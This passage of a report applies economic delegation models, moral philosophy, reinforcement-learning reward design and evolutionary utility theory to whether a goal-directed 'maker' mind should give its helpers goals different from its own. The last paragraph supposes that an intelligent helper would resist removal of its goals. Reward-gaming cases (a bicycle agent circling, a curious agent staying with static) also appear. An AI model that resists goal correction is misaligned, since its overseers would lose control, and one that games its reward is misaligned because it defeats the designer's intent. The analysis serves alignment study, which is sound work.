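In the first model, k stood for the extra productivity that comes from interest. Economists have a precise account of one way this can happen. In the model of Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, a project succeeds with a probability equal to the worker's effort, which costs the worker e²/2. The employer can't observe effort but can pay a bonus for success. The worker may also care about the project, as a doctor cares about saving lives. Effort is then simply

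e = bonus + motivation

so each unit of motivation saves the employer a unit of bonus. If the worker cares less about success than the employer does and has no attractive offers elsewhere, the best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to each of them. When success is worth 0.5 to the employer, and leaving fixed wages aside, the results are:

| Worker's motivation | Best bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
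|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 35% | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 45% | 0.20 |

The motivated worker in the table is a bargain because they want the employer's own project to succeed. Besley and Ghatak also consider workers who believe in a somewhat different mission, such as teachers who would prefer another curriculum. If such a mismatch lowers motivation from 0.4 to 0.1, the employer has to raise the bonus to 0.2, and still gets a success rate of only 30 per cent and an expected gain of 0.09. The model is therefore another argument for the ally principle, because the employer gains from hiring motivated workers and gains most when they share the employer's goal.

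Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much money scientists' interest in their work is worth to employers. Many scientists enjoy publishing, so firms that allow it might be expected to pay them less. Simply comparing salaries can hide this, because the best scientists get both more freedom and more money. Suppose one biologist could earn 90 with freedom to publish or 120 without, and a less able one could earn 60 or 80. If the first chooses freedom and the second doesn't, free scientists seem to earn more, 90 against 80, even though freedom would cut either one's pay by a quarter.

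Stern got around this by studying biologists who had several job offers as they finished postdoctoral work, and comparing each person's offers. Firms that let employees publish offered 25 per cent less on average. The pattern held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person.

An employer who pays a quarter less can hire a third more people with the same money, which has the same effect as setting k at about 1.33. With f at 0.4, enthusiasts would then produce 533 pages, still slightly more than the 500 from supervised generalists.

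A maker of minds couldn't count on this saving. Firms get the discount because scientists want money for other things but will give some of it up to do research they like. A maker doesn't have to build researchers that want money. It also doesn't have to build ones that find work tiring, so the problem that Besley and Ghatak's bonuses solve needn't arise. A mind with no wish to do anything else will work as hard as its hardware allows, whether or not it finds the subject interesting.

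That removes most of the human reasons to expect k to be above 1. If k is 1, enthusiasts with f at 0.4 produce 400 pages, fewer than even the supervised generalists. To win, they would need more relevant interests or some other advantage. Perhaps a mind that explores for the sake of exploring finds tools that a mind thinking only about B would never look for. That advantage would come from how limited minds search, not from how they are motivated.

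### When the interest stops being useful

An enthusiast's work can also become more or less useful as a project goes on. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, discusses Stern's result alongside a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein of when scientists should choose their own research and when a firm should direct it. In their model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it is worth anything. Scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, but they may use that freedom to pursue research that doesn't lead to the product.

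A scientist left free might follow the useful line of research 40 per cent of the time, and want an extra 20 in pay to follow it always. At an early stage, following it might be worth only 10 on average, because so much can still go wrong later. A free scientist then adds 4, while a directed one adds 10 − 20 = −10. At the last stage, following it might be worth 100, so a free scientist adds 40 and a directed one adds 100 − 20 = 80. The firm should therefore leave scientists free at the beginning and direct them towards the end.

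The scientist's liking for freedom is a human trait, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If supervision uses up the equivalent of 20 pages, the same calculation applies to a mind mapping B. That mind might sensibly start with enthusiasts, while almost any part of mathematics could turn out to matter, and switch to supervised workers as the gaps in the map become fewer and better defined.

Enthusiasts may make the change difficult. Besley and Ghatak warn that organisations whose members believe in a mission tend to be conservative and resist innovation, and that a public agency may lose its motivation when new politicians change its policies. If the mind has built researchers who love algebra, and B turns out to depend on geometry, their interest becomes a handicap. Researchers who love mathematics in general would cope better, which supports Salamon's choice of a broad interest over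 a narrow one.

A broad interest doesn't help at the end, though. When the map lacks only three results, perhaps a fiftieth of the enthusiasts' work will bear on those three. Even with k at 1.5, kf is then 0.03, and almost any other workforce would do better. The mind would want to replace the enthusiasts, but they would still be using its computers and would still want to do mathematics.

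## Delegates who investigate more because they disagree

The ally principle came from a model in which the agency already knew the fact that the legislature needed. Many helpers have to find out the fact first. A surveyor that the paperclip mind sends to look for iron knows no more than its maker until it starts drilling, and it may stop early if it already feels sure of the answer. Several economists have found that in such cases the one choosing an agent can do better with an agent who disagrees, because disagreement changes how hard the agent looks.

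### An agent that is less sure

Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, begin with a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. One of them is right, and both politicians get 1 if the minister picks it and 0 otherwise. The minister can find out which it is at a cost c, which the president neither shares nor cares about. A minister who investigates ends up with 1 − c. One who doesn't will pick the likelier policy, and expects to be right as often as their confidence in it implies. So the minister investigates only if

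1 − c > confidence in the first guess

Suppose the president is 80 per cent confident in R, and c is 0.3. A minister who shares that confidence expects 0.8 from guessing and 0.7 from investigating, so picks R without investigating, and the president expects that choice to be right 80 per cent of the time. A minister who is only 60 per cent confident in R expects 0.6 from guessing, so investigates and is always right. The president does better with the second minister, although all three want the same thing.

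Nothing in this example counts against appointing the most uncertain minister available. In the full model something does, because ministers also choose what to learn about. One who leans towards R takes care not to miss R when it is right, and pays less attention to the chance that L is. Learning costs the minister an amount λ for each unit by which it reduces their uncertainty. With λ at about 0.62, the model gives these results for a president who is 80 per cent confident in R:

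| Minister's confidence in R | Picks R when R is right | Picks L when L is right | Right overall, in the president's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 99% | 21% | 83% |
| 67% | 94% | 63% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 25% | 42% | 97% | 53% |

The minister at 25 per cent investigates and still does far worse than the one at 90 per cent, who never investigates. The best choice is a minister who leans the same way as the president, but less. Ilinov and colleagues prove that this minister's odds should be the square root of the president's, whatever λ is. The president thinks R is four times as likely as L, so the minister should think it twice as likely. In a later version of the paper, they state that a small misalignment always does more good than harm.

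A minister whose tastes differ from the president's can act just like one whose beliefs differ. Suppose a minister shares the president's 80 per cent confidence but also has a fondness for L, worth 0.28 whenever they choose it, right or wrong. This minister makes exactly the same choices as the one at 67 per cent. Ilinov and colleagues prove that differences in taste and belief are equivalent in this way whenever every action is simply right or wrong. With other payoffs the equivalence can fail, and the right taste may then do better than any belief. This matters for makers and successors because a fondness for L is a final goal, though a small one, that the president doesn't have.

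### Advisers with someone to convince

Unlike these ministers, who make the decision themselves, an adviser has to convince somebody else. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows that this can give the adviser a reason to investigate harder.

Suppose the paperclip mind is choosing where to sink a shaft, and its loss is the squared distance in metres between the shaft and the iron. The mind's best guess for the iron's location is a point marked 0, and its surveyor's best guess is 10 metres further north. Each thinks its own guess has a variance of 100. A successful survey gives a reading with an error variance that is also 100, so each will move its guess halfway to the reading.

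Without a reading, the mind will dig at 0. The surveyor then expects a loss of 100 from uncertainty and another 10² = 100 because it thinks the mind is digging 10 metres from the right place. A reading halves the uncertainty to 50 and the disagreement to 5 metres, which reduces the expected loss to 50 + 5² = 75. The surveyor therefore gains 125 from a successful survey, whereas a surveyor that agreed with the mind would gain only the 50 from reduced uncertainty. Che and Kartik call the additional 75 the persuasion motive, because the dissenter expects the evidence to show that it was right.

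If a survey with a chance p of success requires 125p² in effort from the surveyor, the like-minded surveyor will choose a 20 per cent chance and the dissenter a 50 per cent chance. The mind estimates its expected loss at 90 with the like-minded surveyor and 75 with the dissenter.

So far the mind has seen every reading. A surveyor that can hide readings, but not fake them, will hide some that point south. The mind knows this, so it treats silence as a sign of a reading that points south. If it expects half of all surveys to succeed, it will respond to silence by digging about 1.5 metres south of 0, and the surveyor will hide readings between about 3 and 23 metres south. The surveyor reveals readings further south than that, because otherwise the mind would dig too far north even by the surveyor's own estimate. The mind loses information this way. But the surveyor doesn't want the shaft to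 move south for lack of evidence, which adds at least 31 to its gain from having a reading to show. Che and Kartik call this second motive avoiding prejudice.

If the adviser's effort were fixed, the mind would do best with a like-minded adviser, because one who disagrees hides some readings. Che and Kartik prove that when effort can vary, some difference of opinion is always better than none. When the difference is small, the mind loses almost nothing from concealment and gains more than that from the extra effort.

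They give the example of Galileo, who had to persuade people that the Earth moves. He argued that someone shut inside a smoothly sailing ship can't tell whether it is moving, and so arrived at a principle of relativity. They also report a simple regression in which majority opinions of the US Supreme Court are longer when more judges dissent. This is weak evidence that disagreement leads to more inquiry, since the majority may need more pages just to answer the dissenters.

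Che and Kartik argue that the principal, the person who delegates, should keep the final decision. Suppose the mind lets the surveyor decide where to place the shaft. Without a reading, the surveyor digs at its own best guess and expects a loss of 100. With a reading, it expects a loss of 50. It now gains only 50 from a reading, the same as a like-minded surveyor, because it no longer has anyone to persuade. The mind gets less effort from the surveyor and a shaft that it thinks is in the wrong place.

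Aghion and Tirole reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a helper shows more initiative when its superior interferes less. Che and Kartik attribute the difference to what happens when neither side learns anything. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the two sides then agree to do nothing, so the helper doesn't have to fear a decision it dislikes. In Ilinov and colleagues' model, it makes no difference who decides, because actions are only right or wrong and a president who has picked the best minister would follow the minister's advice anyway.

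### When the adviser wants something else

Now suppose that the surveyor agrees with the mind about where the iron is, but prefers shafts to be 10 metres north of it. The surveyor has no reason to expect a reading to move the mind north, so if the mind sees every reading, the surveyor gains the same 50 as one with no bias. If the surveyor can hide readings, it will work harder to avoid prejudice, but the mind will also lose information, so a slight bias may not help the mind overall. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, the principal does worse as the adviser's bias grows from zero, and does better than with an unbiased adviser only once the bias is large.

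A surveyor can also combine the two kinds of difference. One that believes the iron is 10 metres north, and likes shafts 5 metres south of the iron, will want exactly what the mind wants once there is a reading. It never hides anything, and it gains 75 from a successful survey instead of 50. If it believed the iron was 100 metres north and liked shafts 50 metres south of it, it would still hide nothing and would gain 2,550. In the model, the mind can increase this gain as far as the supply of candidates allows.

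The ally principle holds in Bengt Holmström's work on delegation from the 1970s, where agents already know the facts. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) shows that it can fail when the agent has to find out the facts and the principal can forbid some decisions.

Suppose the iron may be anywhere along a 100-metre line, so a surveyor with no information would dig at 50. The mind can make a failed survey worse for the surveyor by forbidding shafts between 40 and 60. An unbiased surveyor whose survey fails then has to dig at 40 or 60, which adds 10² = 100 to its expected loss, so it tries harder to succeed. But when it fails, the mind's expected loss also rises by 100.

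A surveyor that likes shafts 2 metres too far north would dig at 52 if it knew nothing. The mind can forbid shafts between 42 and 62 instead. A failed survey still adds 100 to the surveyor's loss, so the surveyor works just as hard. After a failed survey, it is indifferent between 42 and 62, and if it picks 42, the mind's additional loss is only 8² = 64. The mind's loss is therefore 36 lower when the survey fails, but 2² = 4 higher when it succeeds, because the shaft is then 2 metres off. The mind gains overall if fewer than nine surveys in ten succeed.

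Ball and Gao prove that some small bias is better than none if losses are quadratic, the possible states are spread symmetrically, and

c′(e₀) / c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀

Here e₀ is the chance of success that an unbiased agent would choose if nothing were forbidden, and c is the cost of effort. The left side measures how strongly effort responds when knowledge becomes more valuable, and the right side is the chance of failure. The best bias tends to be small. In the paper's main numerical example, it never exceeds about 4.5 metres on the 100-metre line, whereas a surveyor that already knew the answer would be worth delegating to even with a bias of almost 50 metres.

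### Why a designer could do without the disagreement

A minister who shares the president's 80 per cent confidence still has a different goal, because the minister wants to avoid work as well as choose the right policy, and the president doesn't care about the work. The useful disagreement in beliefs makes up for this difference in goals. A president has to accept the difference because ministers come with their own dislike of effort, but a maker could leave the dislike out. With c at 0, a minister with 80 per cent confidence investigates and is always right, without anyone having to distort its beliefs.

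Ball and Gao acknowledge that the principal in their model would most prefer an unbiased agent who can learn the facts without effort, "but such an agent may not be available".

*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on LessWrong, warns against inferring much about AI from existing economic models because they are brittle and describe different situations. One commenter on the essay compares an AI's motivational system to a contract, except that the AI's builder sets it directly. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a principal can pay to shift an agent's tastes within limits but can't rewrite its objective. The more freely a maker can set its successor's goals, the less it needs to introduce one distortion to correct another.

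A maker shouldn't always remove the reluctance completely, though, because investigation uses computing power that the maker could use for something else. Suppose finding out which policy is right uses resources worth 0.3 to the maker. A maker that is 80 per cent confident would rather guess, and expect 0.8, than investigate and end up with 0.7. An exact copy would also guess, but the doubter at 60 per cent would investigate and leave its maker worse off by 0.1. If investigating used only 0.1, the copy would investigate without any extra doubt. Once a copy shares its maker's beliefs and values resources as its maker does, the earlier proof applies again, and no equally able agent can do better.

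Che and Kartik consider a human version of this, in which the decision-maker must pay advisers enough to take the job, so the wage has to compensate them for their effort. They find that a dissenter is still the better choice if the decision-maker cares more about the decision, relative to money, than the advisers do, or if the advisers expect that someone closer to the decision-maker's opinion will replace them if they refuse. Neither condition holds for a copy, because it weighs decisions against resources just as its maker does and doesn't need an incentive to take the job.

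*Delegation of Learning* assumes that gathering information takes time but no other resources, which avoids the question of who should supply them. A maker could also make its helper as impatient as itself.

Ilinov and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have used this trick. If selection favours survival regardless of mental effort, they say, it would give people distorted beliefs of the kind their rule recommends, with a 20 per cent chance feeling like 33 per cent. People do tend to overweight small probabilities. But the suggestion rests on the same doubtful assumption, because thinking takes food and time, and both affect survival.

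The remaining case is a maker that can't set its helpers' willingness to work. Perhaps its methods for building minds always produce searchers that stop once they feel fairly sure, and it can adjust only how sure they feel at the start. It might then do well to make them start out doubtful.

The doubt would affect their other decisions too. Suppose a bet pays 1 if R is right and loses 2 if L is, with no chance to investigate. A minister who is 60 per cent confident in R would decline it, expecting to lose 0.2, while the president would expect to gain 0.4. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when an agent shares a principal's payoffs but not her beliefs, she should want to delegate every possible decision to it only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size,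 she comes to expect the same. A maker that has deliberately distorted a helper's beliefs has a reason not to trust it in this way, and should use it only for the job for which the distortion was useful.

Most of the helpers in these models would not make values more diverse. For example, the surveyor that expects iron in the north wants the shaft to hit the iron, as its maker does. Their disagreement about where the iron is also shrinks as the surveyor takes readings, from 10 metres to 5 after one reading and to 1 metre after nine.

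Evidence does not remove differences in taste. The minister who is fond of L will still be fond of it when everyone knows that R is right, and the surveyor that likes its shafts 2 metres too far north will still like them there however much evidence it collects. These are differences in final goals, but they are small, and the agents otherwise want what their makers want. A mind that calculated the best bias for one surveyor would have a reason to give the same bias to every surveyor doing the same work.

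## When aiming at a different goal achieves more of the original one

A surveyor that shares the paperclip mind's goal and doesn't mind hard work may still miss the iron because it forgets where it has drilled or lacks the time to work out what each hole implies. The proof that no goal can beat the maker's own doesn't cover successors with these limits, so a successor with a different goal may serve the maker better.

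### Kate and the tennis player

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well on the whole. The main example is the self-interest theory, which gives each person one ultimate aim, that their own life go as well as possible.

Kate wants above all to write good books. This desire makes her work rewarding, but she often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed for a while. If she cared much less about her books, she would stop in time, but the work would bore her. Suppose rewarding work adds 80 to her happiness and the depressions take away 25, which leaves 55. If she cared less, she would get 30. If a good life is a happy one, Kate does better by wanting good books more than happiness, even though she sometimes knowingly makes herself less happy.

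Parfit argues that the theory doesn't fail in its own terms here. Under the theory, Kate should make her life go well, so she should keep caring about her books more than about herself. A maker could reason in the same way. If U were Kate's happiness and V the quality of her books, the maker would choose V as its successor's goal.

Kate can't get the full 80 because human nature doesn't allow for an enthusiast who always stops in time. A maker of minds might be able to build one, just as it could build researchers that never get bored, so Kate's example is only weak evidence about makers.

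Another of Parfit's cases is more relevant, though he dismisses it as not worth discussing. Someone steals whenever he believes he won't be caught, and he is often wrong. Parfit blames the thief's incompetence, so he sees no objection to the theory. But a maker doesn't care whether the theory or the thief is at fault. If it can build only agents that judge risk poorly, it will do better to build honest agents.

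Peter Railton (1984) makes a similar argument about consequentialism, here the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Someone can accept this standard without calculating consequences before they act. Suppose that immediate help is best in 90 emergencies out of 100, and that in 40 of them anyone who stops to think will arrive too late. People who always help at once will do the wrong thing 10 times, and people who always think first will do it 40 times. Pausing only in the 10 cases where immediate help isn't best would be better still, but Railton thinks that nobody could develop so precise a habit. Calculating everything also leads to a regress, because people would first have to calculate how long to spend calculating.

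The paperclip mind has limited computing power, so it has the same reason to give its helpers quick habits. But a mining helper that dodges falling rocks by habit, without first calculating the effect on paperclip production, still has paperclips as its only goal.

Railton describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game itself. He does, plays better, and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. Yet he would have given up the new attitude if his game hadn't improved. Railton thinks people can likewise pursue many things for their own sake while remaining ready to stop if they conflict with their larger aim.

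Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that this doesn't solve the problem for friendship, because the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. A friend who would leave if the friendship stopped doing enough good is a different sort of friend. But a maker would welcome such a condition in a successor, because a mathematician that loved its subject only while doing so helped with the map would stop when the map was finished. Such a mathematician would also add little to value diversity, because the maker's goal would still determine what it was allowed to love.

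### The designer's reward and the agent's reward

Computer scientists have tested the idea with reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to act in ways that raise the total. Engineers usually make the reward measure what they want. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ask whether engineers should do this. They distinguish the designer's reward, which measures how well the agent serves the designer, from the agent's reward, which the agent tries to raise.

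Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already defined the best reward for an agent. It is the reward r for which

E[F(h) | the agent learns from r]

is highest, where h is the history of the agent's life and F(h) is the designer's score for that life. This is the maker's choice of V in different notation.

To find the best reward, the designer tries out many candidates. The designer gives each one to an agent in a simulated world, lets the agent live there for a while, and scores what it achieves by the designer's measure. Because the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best reward can't do worse than it, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

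In one of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor where a worm can appear at the far end. There is only one worm at a time, and when the bird eats it, another appears in one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan far ahead, but it notices a worm only when standing on it, and it can't remember which corridors it has just found empty.

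Each candidate reward combines a reward for eating with a reward for variety. The variety part is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Sorg and colleagues ran each bird for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials:

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Has the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
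| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Has the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that cares only about worms eats almost none, presumably because it keeps following plans based on false beliefs about where worms appear. A bird that moves at random at least enters other corridors by chance.

Of the birds without a memory, the one that eats the most worms has a reward that gives eating a weight of 0.147 and variety a weight of 0.989. It gets 0.147 for having eaten a worm and 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89 for doing something it hasn't done for ten steps, so it is rewarded much more for variety than for eating.

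### Why the advantage shrinks as the agent improves

The last bird in the table remembers which corridors it has searched since its last meal, and it eats one and a half times as many worms as the bird that loves variety. It doesn't need to love variety, because it can work out when to try another corridor.

Sorg and colleagues measured how the advantage depends on the bird's ability to plan. In their version of the experiment, the bird can always see the worm but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that can't plan at all moves at random, whatever its reward. One that plans eight or more steps ahead can foresee a meal from anywhere on the grid, so the designer's own reward is already the best. For birds between these extremes, the right reward helps a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would.

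They conjecture, in line with the earlier proof, that a designer never gains by giving an unlimited agent a different reward.

This seems to support Byrnes's guess that practical considerations would matter less to powerful AI than to people, but their importance depends on how capable an agent is relative to its task. Eight steps are enough for a grid with nine squares, while a proof may take thousands. A maker with more capable helpers would probably give them harder problems. A mind far more capable than any human mathematician could still be as lost in some parts of mathematics as the bird is in its corridors.

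A designer can also spend resources on making its helpers more capable instead of changing what they want. Suppose giving birds a memory uses part of a fixed budget, so the designer can run fewer of them. Birds that love variety catch about 65 per cent as many worms as birds that remember (0.0745/0.1153). The designer should therefore choose the love of variety only if memory uses more than about 35 per cent of the budget.

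Searching for a good reward also uses resources. The designers could run their birds through many simulated lives, but a mind that wants a map of B can't draw the whole map thousands of times to find out which kind of mathematician draws it best. It would have to choose its mathematicians' tastes by testing them on smaller problems.

Sorg and colleagues found some evidence that this could work. In another of their worlds, the middle of the grid is a dark room where the bird can't tell two positions apart. A bird with the designer's reward keeps walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward makes the bird strongly dislike places where its predictions fail, so it goes round the room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, close to the maximum of about 0.0903.

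Sorg and colleagues then tested this reward in a world with no dark room, where a giant fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 for a bird with the designer's reward. They call this a small and preliminary illustration.

The experiments also bear on value diversity. A bird that forgets where it has been should love variety, while one that gets confused in certain places should dislike being confused. A maker would therefore have a reason to give helpers with different weaknesses different final goals, but helpers with the same weakness could all have the same goal. Rounding off the weights that worked best in the dark room and with the fan gave the designers a single reward that did well in both worlds.

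### Rewards that only speed up learning

A designer who adds rewards to help an agent learn may unintentionally change what it finally does. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal and rode in circles instead. A rider that is rewarded for every metre towards the goal and loses nothing for riding away can collect the reward again on every lap.

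The solution is to take back as much for moving away as the rider gets for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

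where γ is the agent's discount factor, as before. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from 100 metres away to 90 earns the rider 10, and riding back loses it 10, so a full circle earns nothing.

With γ below 1, the discounted rewards along any endless path add up to −Φ(start), because each later potential is added once and subtracted once. The agent can't change that total, so its best policy stays the same.

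Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these additional rewards learns in exactly the same way as one without them that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. In this report's terms, the potential therefore changes the agent's initial beliefs but not its final goal, so it adds nothing to value diversity.

This kind of help is meant for agents that will eventually settle on the right behaviour and only need to get there sooner. The bird that forgets where it has looked never reaches that stage. As Sorg and colleagues emphasise, it has to keep exploring for as long as it lives, so its love of variety has to last as well.

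Engineers often use rewards without this guarantee. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reported that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics had relied on simpler additional rewards, which can change the best policy.

Rewards for curiosity can also change what an agent does, a problem researchers were still working on in 2025. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for finding surprises stays with something random, such as a screen full of static, instead of doing its job. An AI mathematician rewarded for finding surprises might likewise spend its time computing random digits. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, curious agents tend to seek out danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls". One attempted remedy automatically adjusts the weight the agent gives to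 curiosity.

### Searching for novelty

A goal can also mislead a search even when progress towards it is easy to measure. In a maze, for example, a dead end may lead close to the exit, while the only route out starts in the opposite direction.

The inventors of a method called novelty search showed this in 2011 with simulated robots. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and a program evolved the networks by copying and altering the most successful ones. In ordinary evolutionary search, success meant finishing near the exit. In novelty search, it meant finishing far from where other robots had finished, and the program took no account of the exit except to check whether a robot had reached it. For comparison, the researchers also selected robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze:

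| Maze | Selecting for closeness to the exit | Selecting for novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls missing | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search also took about a third as many trials as selecting for closeness to the exit on the medium maze, 18,274 on average compared with 56,334. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random, because it kept favouring robots that got stuck in dead ends near the exit.

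The bottom row shows how much novelty search depends on the walls. In a closed maze, a robot soon runs out of new places to finish unless it learns to get round corners. If two outer walls are removed, it can always finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Mathematics is more like the open maze, since anyone can keep multiplying new pairs of numbers forever. So Salamon's mathematicians would need a sense of which new results are interesting as well as a love of novelty.

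Novelty search also doesn't require anyone to want novelty for its own sake. The robots only turn and drive, and the people who ran the search wanted a robot that could solve the maze. If a maker learned that the direct route to B was full of dead ends, it could tell its researchers to try whatever nobody had tried before. They would do so if they shared the maker's goal and believed what it told them.

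### Why animals want food and sex

Evolution is the best-known example of a process with one criterion producing creatures that want many things. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but people want food, sex, status and much else, often without thinking about descendants.

Singh and colleagues imitated this in their search for rewards. They put an agent in a world with food in one corner and water in another, and scored it by the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't raise this score directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 rewards they tried, every one that did better than the best reward based on food alone also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst spent too little time eating.

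In another of their experiments, agents lived among boxes that were empty for the first half of the agents' lives and had food in them for the second. The best reward made agents like opening boxes, so they played with the empty ones and already knew how to get food when it appeared.

These agents knew nothing at birth about water or boxes. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that such ignorance makes additional wants useful. If an animal fully understood how its actions affected its number of descendants, it would do best to care only about that number. If it makes any mistakes about those effects, it can have more descendants by also caring about actions such as eating.

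In their model, an animal decides whether to accept something, such as a chance to eat. It estimates how much accepting will change its probability of living long enough to reproduce, and calls that change δ. It also gets an amount of pleasure y from the act itself, measured on a scale where success is worth 1. It accepts if

y + δ > 0

Suppose an animal has a 90 per cent chance of success if it eats some fruit and 86 per cent if it doesn't, because a famine may be coming. The animal knows nothing about famines and estimates its chances at 88 per cent if it eats and 90 per cent if it doesn't. Its δ is −0.02, so without pleasure it would leave the fruit. If eating gives it a pleasure of 0.05, the total is 0.03 and it eats. When it sees a leopard beside the fruit, it may estimate its chance at only 70 per cent if it eats. The total is then 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, and it sensibly stays away.

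The same pleasure would harm an animal that understood everything. If eating really reduced its chance of success by 0.03, it would know this and still eat for the pleasure. Pleasure is useful only where it makes up for something the animal doesn't understand. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, an animal needn't enjoy courtship if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

Evolution could in principle have provided the missing knowledge instead, but tastes are much easier to evolve. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection will favour those that eat about the right amount, however complicated the effects of carrots on health are. To build in an understanding of vitamin A, evolution would have to find the right changes among vastly more possible ones.

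In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) describe evolution as an employer, "Nature", that can't tell the individual what it knows. Over many generations, Nature has learned that fatty food is good for survival, but it doesn't know where today's food is. The individual can see the food but doesn't know what fat does for survival. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, Nature can get the individual to choose as well as if the individual had both kinds of knowledge. To do so, the individual has to value actions such as eating for their own sake, as well as offspring. It will then sometimes choose food even when it expects to have fewer offspring as a result, although the choice is the best one by Nature's better estimate.

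Wants like these also help animals learn. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) describes individuals that have to learn the odds of success from experience. An animal that has five offspring can't use them to compare twenty kinds of food, because it can learn almost nothing about any one kind from five births. But it eats thousands of meals, and if nutritious ones taste good, it can learn from every meal.

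The explanation works better for food and sex than for status. Rayo and Robson list prestige among the things people want for their own sake. They also derive a desire to keep up with one's neighbours, but that isn't quite the same as wanting to be above them.

### What a maker could do that evolution couldn't

Evolution isn't an agent and doesn't want descendants or anything else. Rayo and Robson call their Nature a metaphor for trial and error. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) has no chooser, even a metaphorical one. Its simulated animals inherit their rewards from a parent, learn during their lives, and reproduce or die depending on their age and energy. In the bird experiments, the designer compares the rewards and picks the best, but no program does that here.

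Evolution could not have made early animals want descendants and know how to get them, because they had no concept of a descendant, let alone of how vitamin A affected their chances of having one. Unlike evolution, a maker that knows famines happen can build a helper that wants exactly what it wants and tell the helper about famines. The example of evolution therefore supports creating successors with other goals only where the maker has knowledge that it can't pass on, or where its successors are too limited to use that knowledge.

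A maker might have such knowledge if it chose its helpers' tastes by trial and error. It might find, without learning why, that mathematicians who love symmetry do well. But it could still tell mathematicians who shared its own goal that looking for symmetry had worked in the past. The love of symmetry would be worth installing only if they couldn't make good use of this advice. The bird in the corridors can't use advice, since nobody can tell it anything. A helper that can understand why it was made may also be able to follow advice.

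One weakness of advice is that it has to include when to look for symmetry and when to stop, and Railton's emergencies show that people don't always have time to work this out. A taste for symmetry lets the helper quickly weigh it against other things in situations that nobody foresaw. So a taste may still be better for a helper that has to make thousands of small decisions quickly.

Contraception shows what can happen when the helper later becomes more capable. People now understand well how sex leads to children, so by Samuelson and Swinkels' reasoning, a separate desire for sex has lost much of its old use. But people still have the desire, and many use their knowledge to have sex without having children. Rayo and Robson point to a similar change on a larger scale, where fertility fell as incomes rose.

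People have done well by evolution's criterion, since there are more than eight billion of them. But many have fewer children than they could because they choose to do other things. A maker that wanted iron would face the same problem if it gave a dim miner a love of digging in new places and later gave it an excellent map of the iron. The miner would use the map to find places where it had never dug, and might abandon the richest seam because it had already dug there.

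A maker that foresaw this could make such tastes temporary. In the dark-room experiment, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an additional reward for trying actions it had rarely tried. This reward shrank each time the bird repeated an action, so it encouraged exploration at first and then faded. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) goes further, with a method that keeps adjusting the agent's reward during its life to improve its results by the designer's measure. Such an agent has its own goal at any moment, but the designer's goal determines how that goal changes.

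Timing matters more if the helper is intelligent. Once it can foresee that its maker plans to remove its love of digging, it has the usual reason to protect a final goal. The maker would have to remove the love of digging before the helper could resist, or design that love to fade on its own.

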